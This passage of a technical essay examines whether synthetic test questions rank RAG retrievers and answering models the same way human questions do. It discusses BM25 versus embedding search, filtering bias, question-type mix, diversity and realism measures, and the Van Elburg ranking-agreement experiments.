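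The mix of questions can therefore change which retriever scores higher. Suppose BM25 finds the source for 90% of specific questions and 20% of vague ones, while embedding search finds it for 80% and 45%. On a synthetic set in which 90% of the questions are specific, BM25 scores higher, 83% to 76.5%. If only 40% of users' questions are specific, embedding search scores higher, 59% to 48%. The two score the same when about 71% of the questions are specific.

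The style of a question can affect retrieval even when its content stays the same. BM25 ignores word order, so "harrow bridge traffic" scores the same 11.7 as the full sentence. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) shuffled the words of questions from Natural Questions. BM25's results did not change, but those of DPR, an embedding retriever, dropped significantly. Typos, however, can hurt BM25 more. If a user types "Harow", BM25 loses the 5.7 points for the name, and the right passage scores the same as every other passage that mentions a bridge and traffic. An embedding model may still match the misspelt name.

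Some evidence suggests that specific wording favours BM25. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) attributes BM25's lead on business questions to exact terms in the questions, combined with documents that are close in meaning but factually wrong. With ten documents retrieved, BM25 scored about 82% and embedding search 67% on the larger of two collections. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) includes legal searches in which the query shared wording with the paragraphs it cited, and BM25 found every relevant paragraph while an embedding model found none.

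In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, BM25 still led by 60% to 50% on the same collection after the questions were paraphrased, so copied phrases don't fully explain its advantage. It may have kept its lead because a paraphrase normally keeps names and product codes. Embedding search also uses shared words. *What Are You Token About?* (2022) translated DPR's embeddings into ranked lists of words, and for 71% of questions the top word in the question's list occurred in both the question and the right passage. Specific wording probably helps both kinds of search, and the ranking depends on which one it helps more.

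A team can check whether its questions allow easy word matching by counting how often BM25 ranks a correct chunk first. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) uses this test to answer the objection that its synthetic questions copy words from their sources. After the researchers filtered out copied phrases and paraphrased the rest, BM25 succeeded on few of the questions. It succeeded on 22.7% of the human questions in QASPER. A low rate rules out easy word matching, but it doesn't show that the questions resemble those of users, because vague questions would also produce a low rate.

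### Filtering with one of the candidates

The round-trip filter can make two retrievers with equal scores score differently. Suppose a team has 100 synthetic questions and two retrievers, R and S. Each finds the source passage for 60 of the questions, and both succeed on the same 45. That leaves 15 questions that only R gets right, 15 that only S gets right, and 25 that both miss.

If the team filters with R, it keeps only the 60 questions for which R found the source. R then scores 100%, while S finds the source for 45 of the 60 and scores 75%. Filtering turns a tie into a 25-point lead because it deletes all the questions on which only S succeeded.

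A better retriever can lose in the same way. If S finds 70 of the original 100 and R also finds 50 of those, S is ten percentage points ahead of R before filtering. After filtering, S scores 50 out of 60, or 83%, while R scores 100%.

Keeping every question that either retriever can answer would avoid this. In the first case, 75 questions remain and both retrievers score 80%. In the second, 80 remain, and S leads by 87.5% to 75%. The scores are still too high because the hardest questions are gone. A third retriever that had no part in the filtering would also be at a disadvantage.

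The strictness of the filter also matters. Saad-Falcon and colleagues require the retriever to rank the source passage first, while *Promptagator* (2022) accepts it anywhere in the top K results. Under the looser rule, the retriever used for filtering is guaranteed a perfect Hit@K, but another retriever can still score higher on Hit@1. Both projects were filtering training data, where a bias towards one retriever probably does less harm than in a test set.

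Two experiments on other kinds of selection suggest that using a system to select test data can change rankings. *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval* (2024) built 12 evaluation sets in which a search system determined which single passage counted as relevant to each query. Rankings from these sets had an average τ of only 0.616 with the ranking from complete labels, whereas choosing the passage at random could give reliable results. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) covers the reverse case, where researchers use a model to remove easy examples. This changed the order of the models, and the remaining examples could be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the one used for filtering.

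### Difficulty and interaction

These examples have a common structure. Researchers who evaluate search engines often treat a score as a sum of separate effects. In the version set out in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a score is an overall mean plus an effect of the search topic, an effect of the system and random error. For comparing test sets, a similar sum is useful:

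score = system quality + test-set difficulty + interaction

Difficulty has the same value for every system on a given test set, and that value is higher for easier test sets. Interaction is how much a test set raises or lowers a particular system's score beyond the effect of difficulty. If difficulty and interaction are set to zero for the human questions, a system's quality is its score on those questions.

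Suppose retriever X scores 55 on human questions and Y scores 50, and that the synthetic questions are easier by 25 points:

| Test set | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Human questions | 55 | 50 |
| Synthetic questions, difficulty only | 80 | 75 |
| Synthetic questions, with an interaction of 4 points against X and 4 for Y | 76 | 79 |

A difference in difficulty alone does not change X's five-point lead. The interaction favours Y by eight points in total, so Y ranks above X. An interaction smaller than five points would narrow the gap without changing the ranking.

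The earlier calculations split up in the same way:

| Change of test set | Change in scores | Shared part (difficulty) | Interaction | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the reference "1932" to the full sentence | A −0.80, B +0.625 | −0.09 | 0.71 against A and for B | Reverses |
| From 40% to 90% specific questions | BM25 +35, embedding search +17.5 | +26.25 | 8.75 for BM25 and against embedding search | Reverses |
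| From all 100 questions to R's 60 | R +40, S +15 | +27.5 | 12.5 for R and against S | Tie becomes a lead for R |

The average score barely changes in the first row, so a team that looked only at averages would think the two test sets were equivalent.

A mismatch in question or answer form can change a ranking only if the systems being compared differ in something the mismatch affects. The ranking of two answering models that tend to write answers of different lengths can change when the reference answers have the wrong form, and the ranking of BM25 and embedding search can change when the questions are too specific. Two versions of one embedding retriever with slightly different chunk sizes are much less likely to change order, though the results of Ross and colleagues suggest that a retrieval setting can also affect answer length.

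A synthetic test set gives one score per system. Separating that score into the three terms requires also testing the same systems on at least some human questions.

The sum is also only an approximation. Scores cannot go above 100%, so a very easy test set squeezes strong systems together near the top, and a very hard one can squeeze systems together near the bottom. In the 2021 experiment on removing easy examples, all the models scored between roughly 35% and 45% on the hardest sets, where a few questions could change a model's rank. Chance matters more when the gaps are that small. On 100 questions, a hit rate of 60% has a standard error of about five points, which is as large as X's lead over Y.

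## Comparing the wording and content of synthetic and human questions

In the Harrow Bridge examples, synthetic questions are narrower than people's questions and closer to the wording of the documents. Several research groups have checked this assumption by comparing synthetic and human questions directly. Most of these groups don't test RAG systems, so their results can show how large the mismatch is but seldom whether it would change a team's choice of system.

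### What the questions ask for

Teixeira de Lima and colleagues sort questions by the kind of answer that the source passage offers:

| Type | What the passage contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | One unit of information, which an answer gets right or wrong | Which supply voltage to use, asked of a sensor's table of electrical properties |
| Summary | An answer in several parts, so a shorter reply is partly right | The key findings, asked of a paper's conclusion |
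| Reasoning | No stated answer, but enough to infer one | Whether electricity use rose over five years, asked of a company report |
| Unanswerable | Neither an answer nor the means to infer one | Whether a tomato is a fruit, asked of a coffee machine patent |

Llama-3-70b, a 2024 model, wrote questions with Roucher's single prompt and then labelled 95% of them single-fact. A high share is expected because the prompt asks for "a factoid question", but the labelling also inflated it. When four annotators labelled 100 questions from each of six public datasets, Llama-3-70b agreed with their majority vote nearly as well as a single annotator did. But it tended to label summary questions single-fact whenever the parts of the answer stood next to each other. For example, if a passage lists several devices in one sentence, "What devices use a USB cable?" is a summary question, but the model called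 it single-fact. The true share is therefore probably below 95%, though it must still be high.

The same model also labelled the public datasets, so its bias affects both sides of the comparison. The last column below excludes questions it labelled unanswerable.

| Human test set | Single fact | Summary | Reasoning | Unanswerable | Single fact, as a share of answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
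| SQuAD2 (extended SQuAD) | 68.2% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 27.1% | 94% |
| NewsQA (news stories) | 83.0% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 11.7% | 94% |
| Natural Questions | 68.9% | 9.9% | 5.6% | 15.6% | 82% |
| MS MARCO (web search) | 41.8% | 27.9% | 8.8% | 21.5% | 53% |
| PubMedQA (medical abstracts) | 15.8% | 9.9% | 53.9% | 20.3% | 20% |

A synthetic set with 95% single-fact questions has about the same mix of question types as the answerable part of SQuAD2, but a very different mix from MS MARCO or PubMedQA. Whether it is unbalanced depends on what the team's users ask.

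The balance matters if different retrievers do well on different types. Teixeira de Lima and colleagues measured Recall@5 for each type, varying the weight of word matching from 0 to 1. Their results for two types of SQuAD2 question show a reversal:

| Search method | Recall@5 on single-fact questions | Recall@5 on summary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching alone | 85.2% | 75.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 81.8% | 83.4% |
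| Best mix of the two | 89.3% (word-matching weight 0.10) | 83.4% (word-matching weight 0) |

Word matching outscores embedding search by 3.4 points on single-fact questions but trails it by 8.3 points on summary questions. Word matching would therefore score higher on a test set with 95% single-fact questions, while embedding search would score higher on an even mix of the two types, about 83% to 80%.

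This evidence is weaker than it looks because SQuAD2 has few summary questions. Their scores rest on only about 166 questions, so a lead of 8.3 points comes to 14 questions. Embedding search also led on reasoning questions (75.7% to 67.1%), but there were about as few of those. When the researchers added a re-ranker, a second model that reorders the search results, word matching came out ahead on both types. On NewsQA, word matching beat embedding search on every type, although the best weight for a hybrid retriever ranged from 0.20 for summary questions to 1.00 for reasoning questions. Question type clearly affects how best to tune a hybrid retriever, but it changes which of the two basic methods does better only in some set-ups.

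*Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?* (2025) compares human questions with questions that models wrote from Wikipedia passages without further constraints in the prompt. The technology news site The Decoder reports that about 44% of the models' questions called for a detailed explanation, whereas people more often asked for plain facts. Even when answers were as concise as possible, the models' questions needed longer answers than the human ones. People also concentrated on information near the start of a passage, while the models covered the passage more evenly.

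Roucher's prompt and an unconstrained prompt therefore lead to opposite errors, and the prompt seems to matter more than any fixed habit of the model. But a model asked for one type of question may still write another. Teixeira de Lima and colleagues also had an older version of Ragas write 600 questions for each public dataset, half of them by a procedure meant to produce questions that require reasoning. The labelling model found too many single-fact questions in that half as well, though some of the excess may again come from that model's bias.

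### How varied the questions are

A test set can have the right mix of types and still ask everything in the same way. Filice and colleagues measured this for their tool DataMorgana and three alternatives:

- plain prompting, with the same instructions for every document
- the statement-extraction method of Teixeira de Lima and colleagues
- DeepEval with its default settings

All the tools used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate questions about documents from two human test sets. COVID-QA has 2,019 questions that biomedical experts wrote about 147 scientific articles on coronaviruses, and the open version of Natural Questions has 2,889 test questions with Wikipedia passages that answer them. Each tool generated as many questions per document as people had written.

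The researchers used these measures of variety:

- N-gram diversity takes all runs of one word in the test set and divides the number of different runs by the total number. It does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and adds up the four results. The maximum is 4, and higher is more varied.
- Self-repetition is the share of questions that contain a four-word run also found in another question.
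- The compression ratio is the size of the file divided by its size after compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means little variety. The researchers calculated it once for the words and once for their parts of speech, which captures sentence structure.
- Average similarity is the mean cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of questions.

A test set with only two questions, "When did the Harrow Bridge open" and "When did the Harrow Bridge close", has 12 words in total and 7 different ones, a ratio of 0.58. The ratios for runs of two, three and four words are 6/10, 5/8 and 4/6. N-gram diversity is the sum of all four ratios, 2.48. Self-repetition is 1.0, because both questions contain "When did the Harrow".

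| Source of questions | COVID-QA: n-gram diversity | COVID-QA: self-repetition | COVID-QA: average similarity | Natural Questions: n-gram diversity | Natural Questions: self-repetition | Natural Questions: average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 1.517 | 0.920 | 0.301 | 2.662 | 0.533 | 0.068 |
| Statement extraction | 2.358 | 0.613 | 0.265 | 2.981 | 0.144 | 0.074 |
| DeepEval | 2.415 | 0.644 | 0.251 | 2.879 | 0.371 | 0.067 |
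| DataMorgana | 2.536 | 0.372 | 0.249 | 3.016 | 0.140 | 0.052 |
| People | 2.484 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 2.585 | 0.357 | 0.016 |

On the coronavirus articles, 92% of the plain-prompting questions shared four consecutive words with another question, compared with 37% of the experts' questions. DataMorgana was close to the experts on this measure. Its advantage over plain prompting came almost entirely from the question categories in its configuration file. Removing them lowered n-gram diversity on COVID-QA from 2.536 to 1.777, while removing the user categories lowered it only to 2.484. This may be partly because there were 32 combinations of question categories and only four types of user.

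Filice and colleagues also compared how questions begin. They replaced the first five words of each question with their parts of speech, so that "What are the main symptoms" and "What are the typical symptoms" count as the same opening. In sets of 2,019 questions per method about the coronavirus articles, plain prompting produced 573 different openings, DeepEval 859, statement extraction 933 and DataMorgana 1,248. The three most common openings accounted for 15.9% of the plain-prompting questions and 5.8% of DataMorgana's.

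For the experts' questions, though, the figure was 16.7%, so by this measure plain prompting was about as repetitive as the experts, and DataMorgana was much less repetitive. Filice and colleagues argue that this is not a fault in DataMorgana, because the experts were volunteers writing questions for a dataset, not users who needed answers. That objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the measures on which DataMorgana matched the experts.

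It doesn't apply to Natural Questions, whose questions come from people using a search engine. On this dataset, plain prompting's n-gram diversity (2.662) is much closer to the human figure (2.585) than DataMorgana's (3.016). Plain prompting also comes closest on both compression ratios, and DeepEval comes closest on self-repetition. DataMorgana is closest only on average similarity, where every tool is far off. Its questions were about three times as similar to one another in meaning as the Google queries were, even though both covered the same passages.

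More variety doesn't mean that synthetic questions are more like human ones. These diversity measures describe a test set as a whole, and a list of unrelated random sentences would score very well on most of them. Technical vocabulary also raises the scores, because rare terms seldom repeat. Filice and colleagues checked this by comparing sets written for simulated experts and simulated non-experts, and the experts' set scored as more diverse on every measure. Adding simple questions from laypeople could make a test set more realistic while lowering its diversity score.

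The researchers chose not to measure realism because they reasoned that recent models write individual questions so well that the method hardly matters. They checked about 200 of DataMorgana's questions by hand for text quality and relevance to the document, with nearly perfect results. But a question can pass both checks even if a user wouldn't ask it. In their published samples, a question from plain prompting is about how a named protein affects the life cycle of a particular virus, while the biomedical experts' questions include "What is RANBP2?" and "What can respiratory viruses cause?"

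### Whether people find the questions realistic

One way to measure realism is to show people human and synthetic questions without saying which is which. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?*, did this with queries for finding scientific papers. For each pair, two annotators chose the query that someone would be more likely to type into a paper search box, and a third settled disagreements. When one query came from a person and the other directly from a language model, the annotators chose the human query in 82% of cases and the model's in 10%, with 8% ties.

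The researchers then had a language model rate the queries to find out how they differed. The model-written queries contained more separate conditions, were often too specific, and used overly formal wording. Consistent with this, synthetic questions in the Warsaw data of *Beyond Benchmark Scores* had more than twice as many words as students' questions.

Wei and colleagues' own method closed the gap. Annotators preferred its queries to human ones in 12% of cases, preferred the human ones in 10%, and called the other 78% ties. Unlike direct prompting, the method starts from peer reviewers' discussion of a paper instead of the paper's text, shows the model five human queries of a similar kind, and drops queries that rely too heavily on the wording of the paper's title and abstract (36.1% of the first batch). The researchers credit the human examples, but they changed all three things together,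 so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Having people edit model-written queries also helped a good deal. Annotators preferred purely human queries to edited ones in only 26% of cases, preferred the edited ones in 14%, and called 60% ties.

The extra conditions in model-written queries may affect rankings. Wei and colleagues looked at papers that a retriever found with some queries but not with all of them. For these papers, two strong embedding models did as well or better when a query had four or more conditions, while BM25 and an older embedding model did clearly worse. Specific wording therefore doesn't always help word matching. A rare name such as "Harrow" helps BM25, but four conditions described in general terms may scatter its matches over many documents.

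Judgements of realism can also miss differences in wording. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), an instructor wrote 32 multiple-choice questions for a course and had ChatGPT write alternatives to 24 of them, often retrying until a question was acceptable. Students identified the origin of human and ChatGPT questions about equally often (62% and 60% of the time), but the ChatGPT questions were closer to the textbook, with an average similarity of 0.21 compared with 0.14 for the instructor's. The sample is small and from one course, but it suggests that generated questions can stay close to their source even after an expert has approved them.

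### Different queries for the same need

A fairer comparison gives people and models the same starting point. This is possible with UQV100, a collection of search queries for 100 topics, each with a short "backstory" that explains why someone wants the information. Crowdworkers read a backstory and wrote the first query they would enter, without seeing any search results.

In *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?*, Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the same backstories. The prompt described the usual length of human queries and included an example topic with its human queries. Without an example, the model wrote long variants that read like full questions.

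The two sets of queries had little in common. Queries found in both sets made up at least 7.1% of all distinct queries, and at most 13.5% when the researchers ignored differences in punctuation, word endings, very common words and word order. Alaofi and colleagues point out that low overlap doesn't prove the model's queries are unnatural, because more crowdworkers would also have written new queries.

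The search results differed less. The researchers ran every query through BM25 and pooled the top results for each topic. With the top ten results from each query, the human pool included about 191 different documents per topic, compared with 94 to 105 for GPT-3.5. This is partly because people wrote more queries per topic, but the human pool also grew faster with each added query. Among documents already judged relevant, the overlap between the two pools was 43.7% for the top ten results per query and 71.1% for the top 100.

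Alaofi and colleagues wanted to know whether model-written queries could help gather documents for a search test collection, and 71.1% is encouraging for that purpose. The lower figure is more relevant here because a RAG system typically passes on only five or ten chunks. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and a current one would probably follow instructions about style more closely.

### Words that a user could not have known

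Even a natural-sounding question can contain information the user is trying to find. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, measure how often this happens. One UQV100 backstory concerns a friend worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A person might type "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A model's query mentioned prion disease and distinguished classic from variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, using terms that appear in neither the backstory nor any of the human queries.

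To trace where such terms come from, the researchers split every query into concepts (names, phrases and single content words) and checked each one in this order:

1. If the backstory contains the concept or a close paraphrase, it is backstory-supported.
2. If at least 10% of the crowdworkers on that topic used it, it is central to the human queries.
3. If at least one worker used it, it is a rare human choice.
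4. If it is a very common or uninformative term, it is generic and drops out of the count.
5. If it is among the 200 most characteristic terms of the relevant documents and occurs in at least two of them, it is a candidate answer-side concept, meaning one that presupposes knowledge from the documents.

Anything left over is unassigned. The main measure is the share of a query's non-generic concepts that are answer-side.

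Ma and colleagues applied this to 77,004 queries on 100 topics, written by eight models under five kinds of prompt. Overall, 7.40% of non-generic concepts were answer-side, and they occurred in 97 of the 100 topics. The rate varied with the prompt:

| What the prompt added to the backstory | Answer-side share of concepts |
|---|---|
| Instruction to write as an expert | 5.60% |
| Instruction to avoid unsupported concepts, with an example | 6.28% |
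| Nothing | 6.84% |
| Excerpts from relevant documents | 8.02% |
| Ten characteristic terms from relevant documents | 10.16% |

The last two conditions come closest to how teams write RAG test questions, because the model sees document text before it writes. The excerpts raised the rate by only 1.2 points above the plain backstory, so most of the answer-side vocabulary must have come from the models' training, which is plausible for well-known topics such as mad cow disease. RAG test questions may well contain more of this vocabulary, because the question-writing model usually has a passage but no backstory describing what the user already knows. With private documents, the model would know less from training, but nearly all its specialist words would come from the passage.

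The 7.40% is uncertain for two reasons. First, three annotators examined 220 of the flagged concepts and judged that a typical person would need research to know 45.5% of them. Adding the concepts that someone might know from personal experience raises the share to 68.2%. If 68.2% of all the flagged concepts were correctly flagged, about 5% of concepts would be answer-side. Second, a concept that even one crowdworker used can't count as answer-side, so the human rate is zero by definition. The 7.40% therefore measures how much of this vocabulary the models used, but not how much more they used than people do. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a larger crowd would have moved some concepts out of the answer-side group.

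#### Effects on search results

Answer-side concepts noticeably affected retrieval for individual queries. Ma and colleagues deleted them from 14,755 queries and ran the shortened versions through three word-based search systems. The average nDCG@10 score fell by 0.066. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. Deleting the same number of other content words lowered the score less.

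Across all queries, however, the share of answer-side concepts explained less than 2% of the variation in scores once the researchers controlled for the prompt and the query's length. Only about a third of the queries written without document text contained any such concept.

The models' queries retrieved very different documents from the human ones. For human queries, 91% of the top ten results already had relevance judgements, compared with 59% for queries written from the backstory alone and 47% for the expert prompt. The researchers attributed this to differences in vocabulary generally, and much of that vocabulary isn't answer-side. Because nDCG treats unjudged documents as irrelevant, it makes the models' queries look less effective than they are. A measure that tolerates missing judgements ranked the models' queries above the human ones.

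These results come from systems that match words, plus one re-ranker that reordered BM25's results. Ma and colleagues didn't test embedding search on its own, so it is still unclear how answer-side words would affect a comparison between BM25 and an embedding retriever, where they would be most likely to matter.

#### Removing them

Changing the prompt helped only partly. Explicitly telling the model to avoid unsupported concepts reduced the share of queries with at least one answer-side concept from 33.5% to 20.7%. The expert prompt raised that share to 41.5%. It still has the lowest rate in the table above because its queries were longer, so each answer-side concept made up a smaller fraction of the total. The choice of model hardly mattered, since the topic accounted for about 67% of the variation in rates and the model for less than 1%.

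Choosing among finished queries worked much better. For each topic, the researchers had between 455 and 770 candidates from the three prompts without document text, and they picked the one with the fewest answer-side concepts. The chosen query had none in 99 of the 100 topics, and five candidates per topic were enough to achieve this in 95. The chosen queries were somewhat less effective, with an nDCG@10 of 0.157, compared with 0.176 for a random choice. The score rose to 0.174 when the researchers also required a chosen query to use a typical share of the concepts central to the human queries. For the last topic, they got a query without answer-side concepts by generating new queries with a list of terms to avoid.

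The 99% covers only concepts that the automatic procedure detects, and the researchers used the same procedure to select queries and to check the result. The larger obstacle for a RAG team is that the procedure needs many human queries for every topic, so a team that writes synthetic questions because it has no human ones can't use it. UQV100 has about 57 different human queries per topic, and Ma and colleagues know of no other public collection with as many.

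One could instead ask a language model whether a typical user would know each term. Ma and colleagues tried six models as annotators. The models agreed with one another far more than with people. Of the concepts that people thought required research, the models classed 16% to 32% as common knowledge. Filtering terms this way would probably remove some answer-side words but let through many that the question-writing model also took for granted.

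## Ranking the same RAG systems on synthetic and human test sets

Differences in wording matter to a team only if they change which system it picks. Researchers can check this by scoring several RAG systems on both human and synthetic questions and comparing the two rankings. Van Elburg and colleagues did this on Pegasystems' platform. The rankings mostly agreed when the systems differed in how many passages they retrieved, but showed no overall agreement when they differed in which language model wrote the answers.

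### Four pairs of test sets

The study covers four document collections, of which two, SQuAD and ASQA, are public. ASQA consists of deliberately ambiguous questions, and annotators used Wikipedia to write long answers that distinguish the possible meanings. The other two belong to Pegasystems' assistants, one for its product Launchpad and one for its sales staff.

| | SQuAD | ASQA | Launchpad | Sales |
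|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in the collection | 475 | 166 | 378 | 29,987 |
| Average document length in words | 4,319 | 3,522 | 488 | 645 |
| Documents used to write synthetic questions | 20 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Human questions | 100 | 100 | 94 | 99 |
| Synthetic questions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions and answers from prompts adapted from LlamaIndex, five pairs per document (two for Launchpad, where documents are short). The researchers left out the round-trip filter to get a baseline for plain generation, which also meant that no retriever influenced which questions stayed in. One weakness is that all 100 synthetic Sales questions come from 20 documents out of nearly 30,000, so that test set depends heavily on which 20 the software drew.

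The paper prints one example from each test set:

| Test set | Human question | Words in its reference answer | Synthetic question | Words in its reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | "What is the original meaning of the word Norman?" | 1 | Where the Normans came from and how they settled in Normandy (paraphrased) | 28 |
| ASQA | "How many state parks are there in Virginia?" | 34 | "What award did Ethan Peck win at the 2009 Sonoma International Film Festival?" | 12 |
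| Launchpad | "What is a query in data connection?" | 16 | "What is the primary benefit of adding built-on Rulesets in application development?" | 12 |
| Sales | "Can Pega GenAI coach be used on a mobile device?" | 58 | "How can businesses adjust text analysis to meet their specific needs?" | 13 |

Human and synthetic answers differ most clearly in form on SQuAD. Its human reference answers are extractive and average about 4 words, like "Viking" for the question about the Normans. GPT-4o's answers are abstractive, and the one in the table is a full sentence about Norse raiders and the king they swore loyalty to. The human references in the Pegasystems sets are much longer, averaging 70 words for Launchpad and 204 for Sales. The synthetic answers don't vary in length like this across collections, so they are too long to represent SQuAD's human answers and far too short to represent those in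 Sales.

On ASQA, Launchpad and Sales, people write more general and sometimes vague questions, while GPT-4o writes more specific and technical ones. The Virginia question has at least two good answers, since the state had 6 parks in 1936 and 38 in 2016, but the question about the award has only one. SQuAD is the exception, because its human questions are already narrow and the synthetic example combines two questions. The synthetic question from Sales doesn't fit the pattern either. It could apply to many documents, and its reference answer contains little more than the advice to adjust text analysis by configuring advanced settings.

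The references in the Pegasystems sets are long because the assistants drafted them. Few people would write 58 words to answer a yes-or-no question about mobile phones.

### Changing what the retriever returns

Experiment A compares four retriever settings, all with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model: at most one, five or ten chunks, and ten chunks with no minimum similarity. Van Elburg and colleagues scored each system on the word-based, embedding-based and three LLM-judge measures described earlier. Every test question has an answer, so they count each refusal as an error, reported as the "false negative rate", and give the refused question zero on all the other measures.

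The table shows τ between the human and the synthetic ranking of the four set-ups, with the measures in order of average agreement:

| Measure | Mean | ASQA | Launchpad | Sales | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
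| Answer relevance | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| False negative rate | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Levenshtein similarity | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Context precision | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.00 | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| All measures | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

If no systems tie, two rankings order (1 + τ) / 2 of the system pairs the same way. The overall mean τ of 0.60 corresponds to agreement on about 80% of pairs. Agreement is 92% for BLEU and 54% for context precision, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

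A single value in this table is weak evidence that two rankings agree. Four systems can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those have a τ of at least 0.67 with any given ranking, so unrelated rankings would reach 0.67 one time in six. The results across datasets are much stronger evidence. ROUGE-L reached 0.67 on all four, which unrelated rankings would do about once in 1,300 tries, so the agreement in experiment A is very unlikely to be chance.

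The synthetic and human test sets agreed on a fairly easy comparison, though. The four set-ups differ in how much context they use, and on most measures and datasets the systems with more context scored higher. According to Pega's *AI Lab* (2026), a forum post by one of the researchers, ten chunks generally gave good results on all four collections with both kinds of questions. A team relying on the synthetic questions would have made the right choice here. But any test set on which extra passages help would put the one-chunk system last, however unnatural its questions. The experiment doesn't include BM25, a second embedding model or another chunk size, and specific wording could favour one candidate over another in those comparisons. So I would read the paper's conclusion that synthetic sets are suitable for tuning retrieval as applying only to the number of passages.

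The rule for refusals probably adds to the agreement. A system that sees only one chunk will often lack the answer, refuse, and score zero on seven measures at once, so several rows of the table would reflect the same refusals.

Context precision may rank the systems differently on synthetic and human test sets because of how its formula treats extra chunks. If the first chunk is relevant, a system that retrieves only that chunk scores 1.0, and retrieving more can't raise the score. If the first chunk is irrelevant, the one-chunk system scores 0, and retrieving more can't lower the score. On the synthetic questions, scores were high at every setting, which suggests that the best chunk usually came first. On most of the human sets, the one-chunk system was clearly worst. The formula can therefore score short result lists higher on easy questions and long ones higher on hard questions, which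 would explain how five of the six pairs on Sales were reversed.

The systems also consistently scored higher on the synthetic questions than on the human ones. This is the difficulty effect described earlier, and it left their ranking mostly unchanged. A team that treated the synthetic scores as estimates of real performance would have overestimated how well its assistant serves users.

### Changing the model that writes the answer

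Experiment B compares five answering models with the retriever back at its baseline settings: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama-7b-instruct and Claude 3 Haiku. The Sales comparison includes only four because Pegasystems retired the Llama model during the study.

| Measure | Mean | ASQA | Launchpad | Sales | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 0.45 | 0.80 | −0.35 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
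| Faithfulness | 0.35 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Answer relevance | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Context precision | −0.12 | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.67 | −0.60 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.20 | −1.00 | 0.60 |
| Levenshtein similarity | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.20 | −1.00 | 0.60 |
| BLEU | −0.35 | −0.80 | 0.40 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| All measures | −0.02 | 0.05 | −0.07 | −0.33 | 0.29 |

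The overall mean of −0.02 corresponds to the synthetic and human rankings agreeing on 49% of model pairs, so on average the synthetic ranking did not predict the human one.

The context precision row means little in this experiment. All the models received the same chunks for a given question, so their scores can differ only because of refusals, noise in the judge, or the judge taking each model's answer into account. Without that row, the overall mean becomes 0.00.

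The negative averages are weak evidence that synthetic questions systematically reverse the order of models. With rankings this short, if the two orders were unrelated, the average over four datasets would have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the −0.30 for ROUGE-L could be due to chance. The results fit no relation about as well as a reversal, but they fit poorly with the strong agreement a team would need.

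The study also doesn't measure how well two human test sets would agree with each other. If two of the models are nearly equal in quality, 100 questions may not be enough to separate them, and a second sample of 100 human questions could also rank them differently. This control would be easy to run on SQuAD, which has over 100,000 questions. Without it, part of the disagreement in experiment B may be due only to the small samples.

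Van der Putten later told Blocks and Files that combining synthetic and human-curated data would probably give the best results (*Synthetic data could help when it comes to evaluating RAGs, researchers find*, 2025).

### Whether task mismatch explains the disagreement

Van Elburg and colleagues see task mismatch as a likely cause of the disagreement in both experiments. In experiment A, agreement was highest on ASQA and Launchpad, where the human and synthetic sets were closest in question and answer length, and lower on SQuAD and Sales. They argue that the mismatch affects the ranking more in experiment B because its systems use different models, which write in different styles, while the systems in experiment A share one answering model and so write alike. This fits the idea that a mismatch changes a ranking only when the systems differ in something the mismatch affects.

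The results only partly support this. Sales has a low average in experiment A only because of context precision. Without that measure, the averages are 0.45 for SQuAD, 0.76 for ASQA, 0.75 for Launchpad and 0.73 for Sales. Only SQuAD is much lower, and the rankings agree about as well on the dataset with the longest human answers as on the two with the smallest mismatch. In experiment B, however, SQuAD has the highest average of the four, although its reference answers are as mismatched as in experiment A.

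Answer length might still explain some of this if we also consider the length of the systems' own answers. Suppose the models write between 30 and 100 words. On SQuAD, the 4-word human references and the one-sentence synthetic ones are both shorter than anything the models write, so ROUGE-L would favour the tersest model on both sets. On Sales, the human references average 204 words, so ROUGE-L would favour the wordiest model on the human set and the tersest on the synthetic one, as in the earlier Harrow Bridge example. The observed values of 0.60 for SQuAD and −1.00 for Sales fit this explanation. ASQA (−0.60) also fits, but Launchpad (−0.20) fits less well. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and four datasets are too few to establish it.

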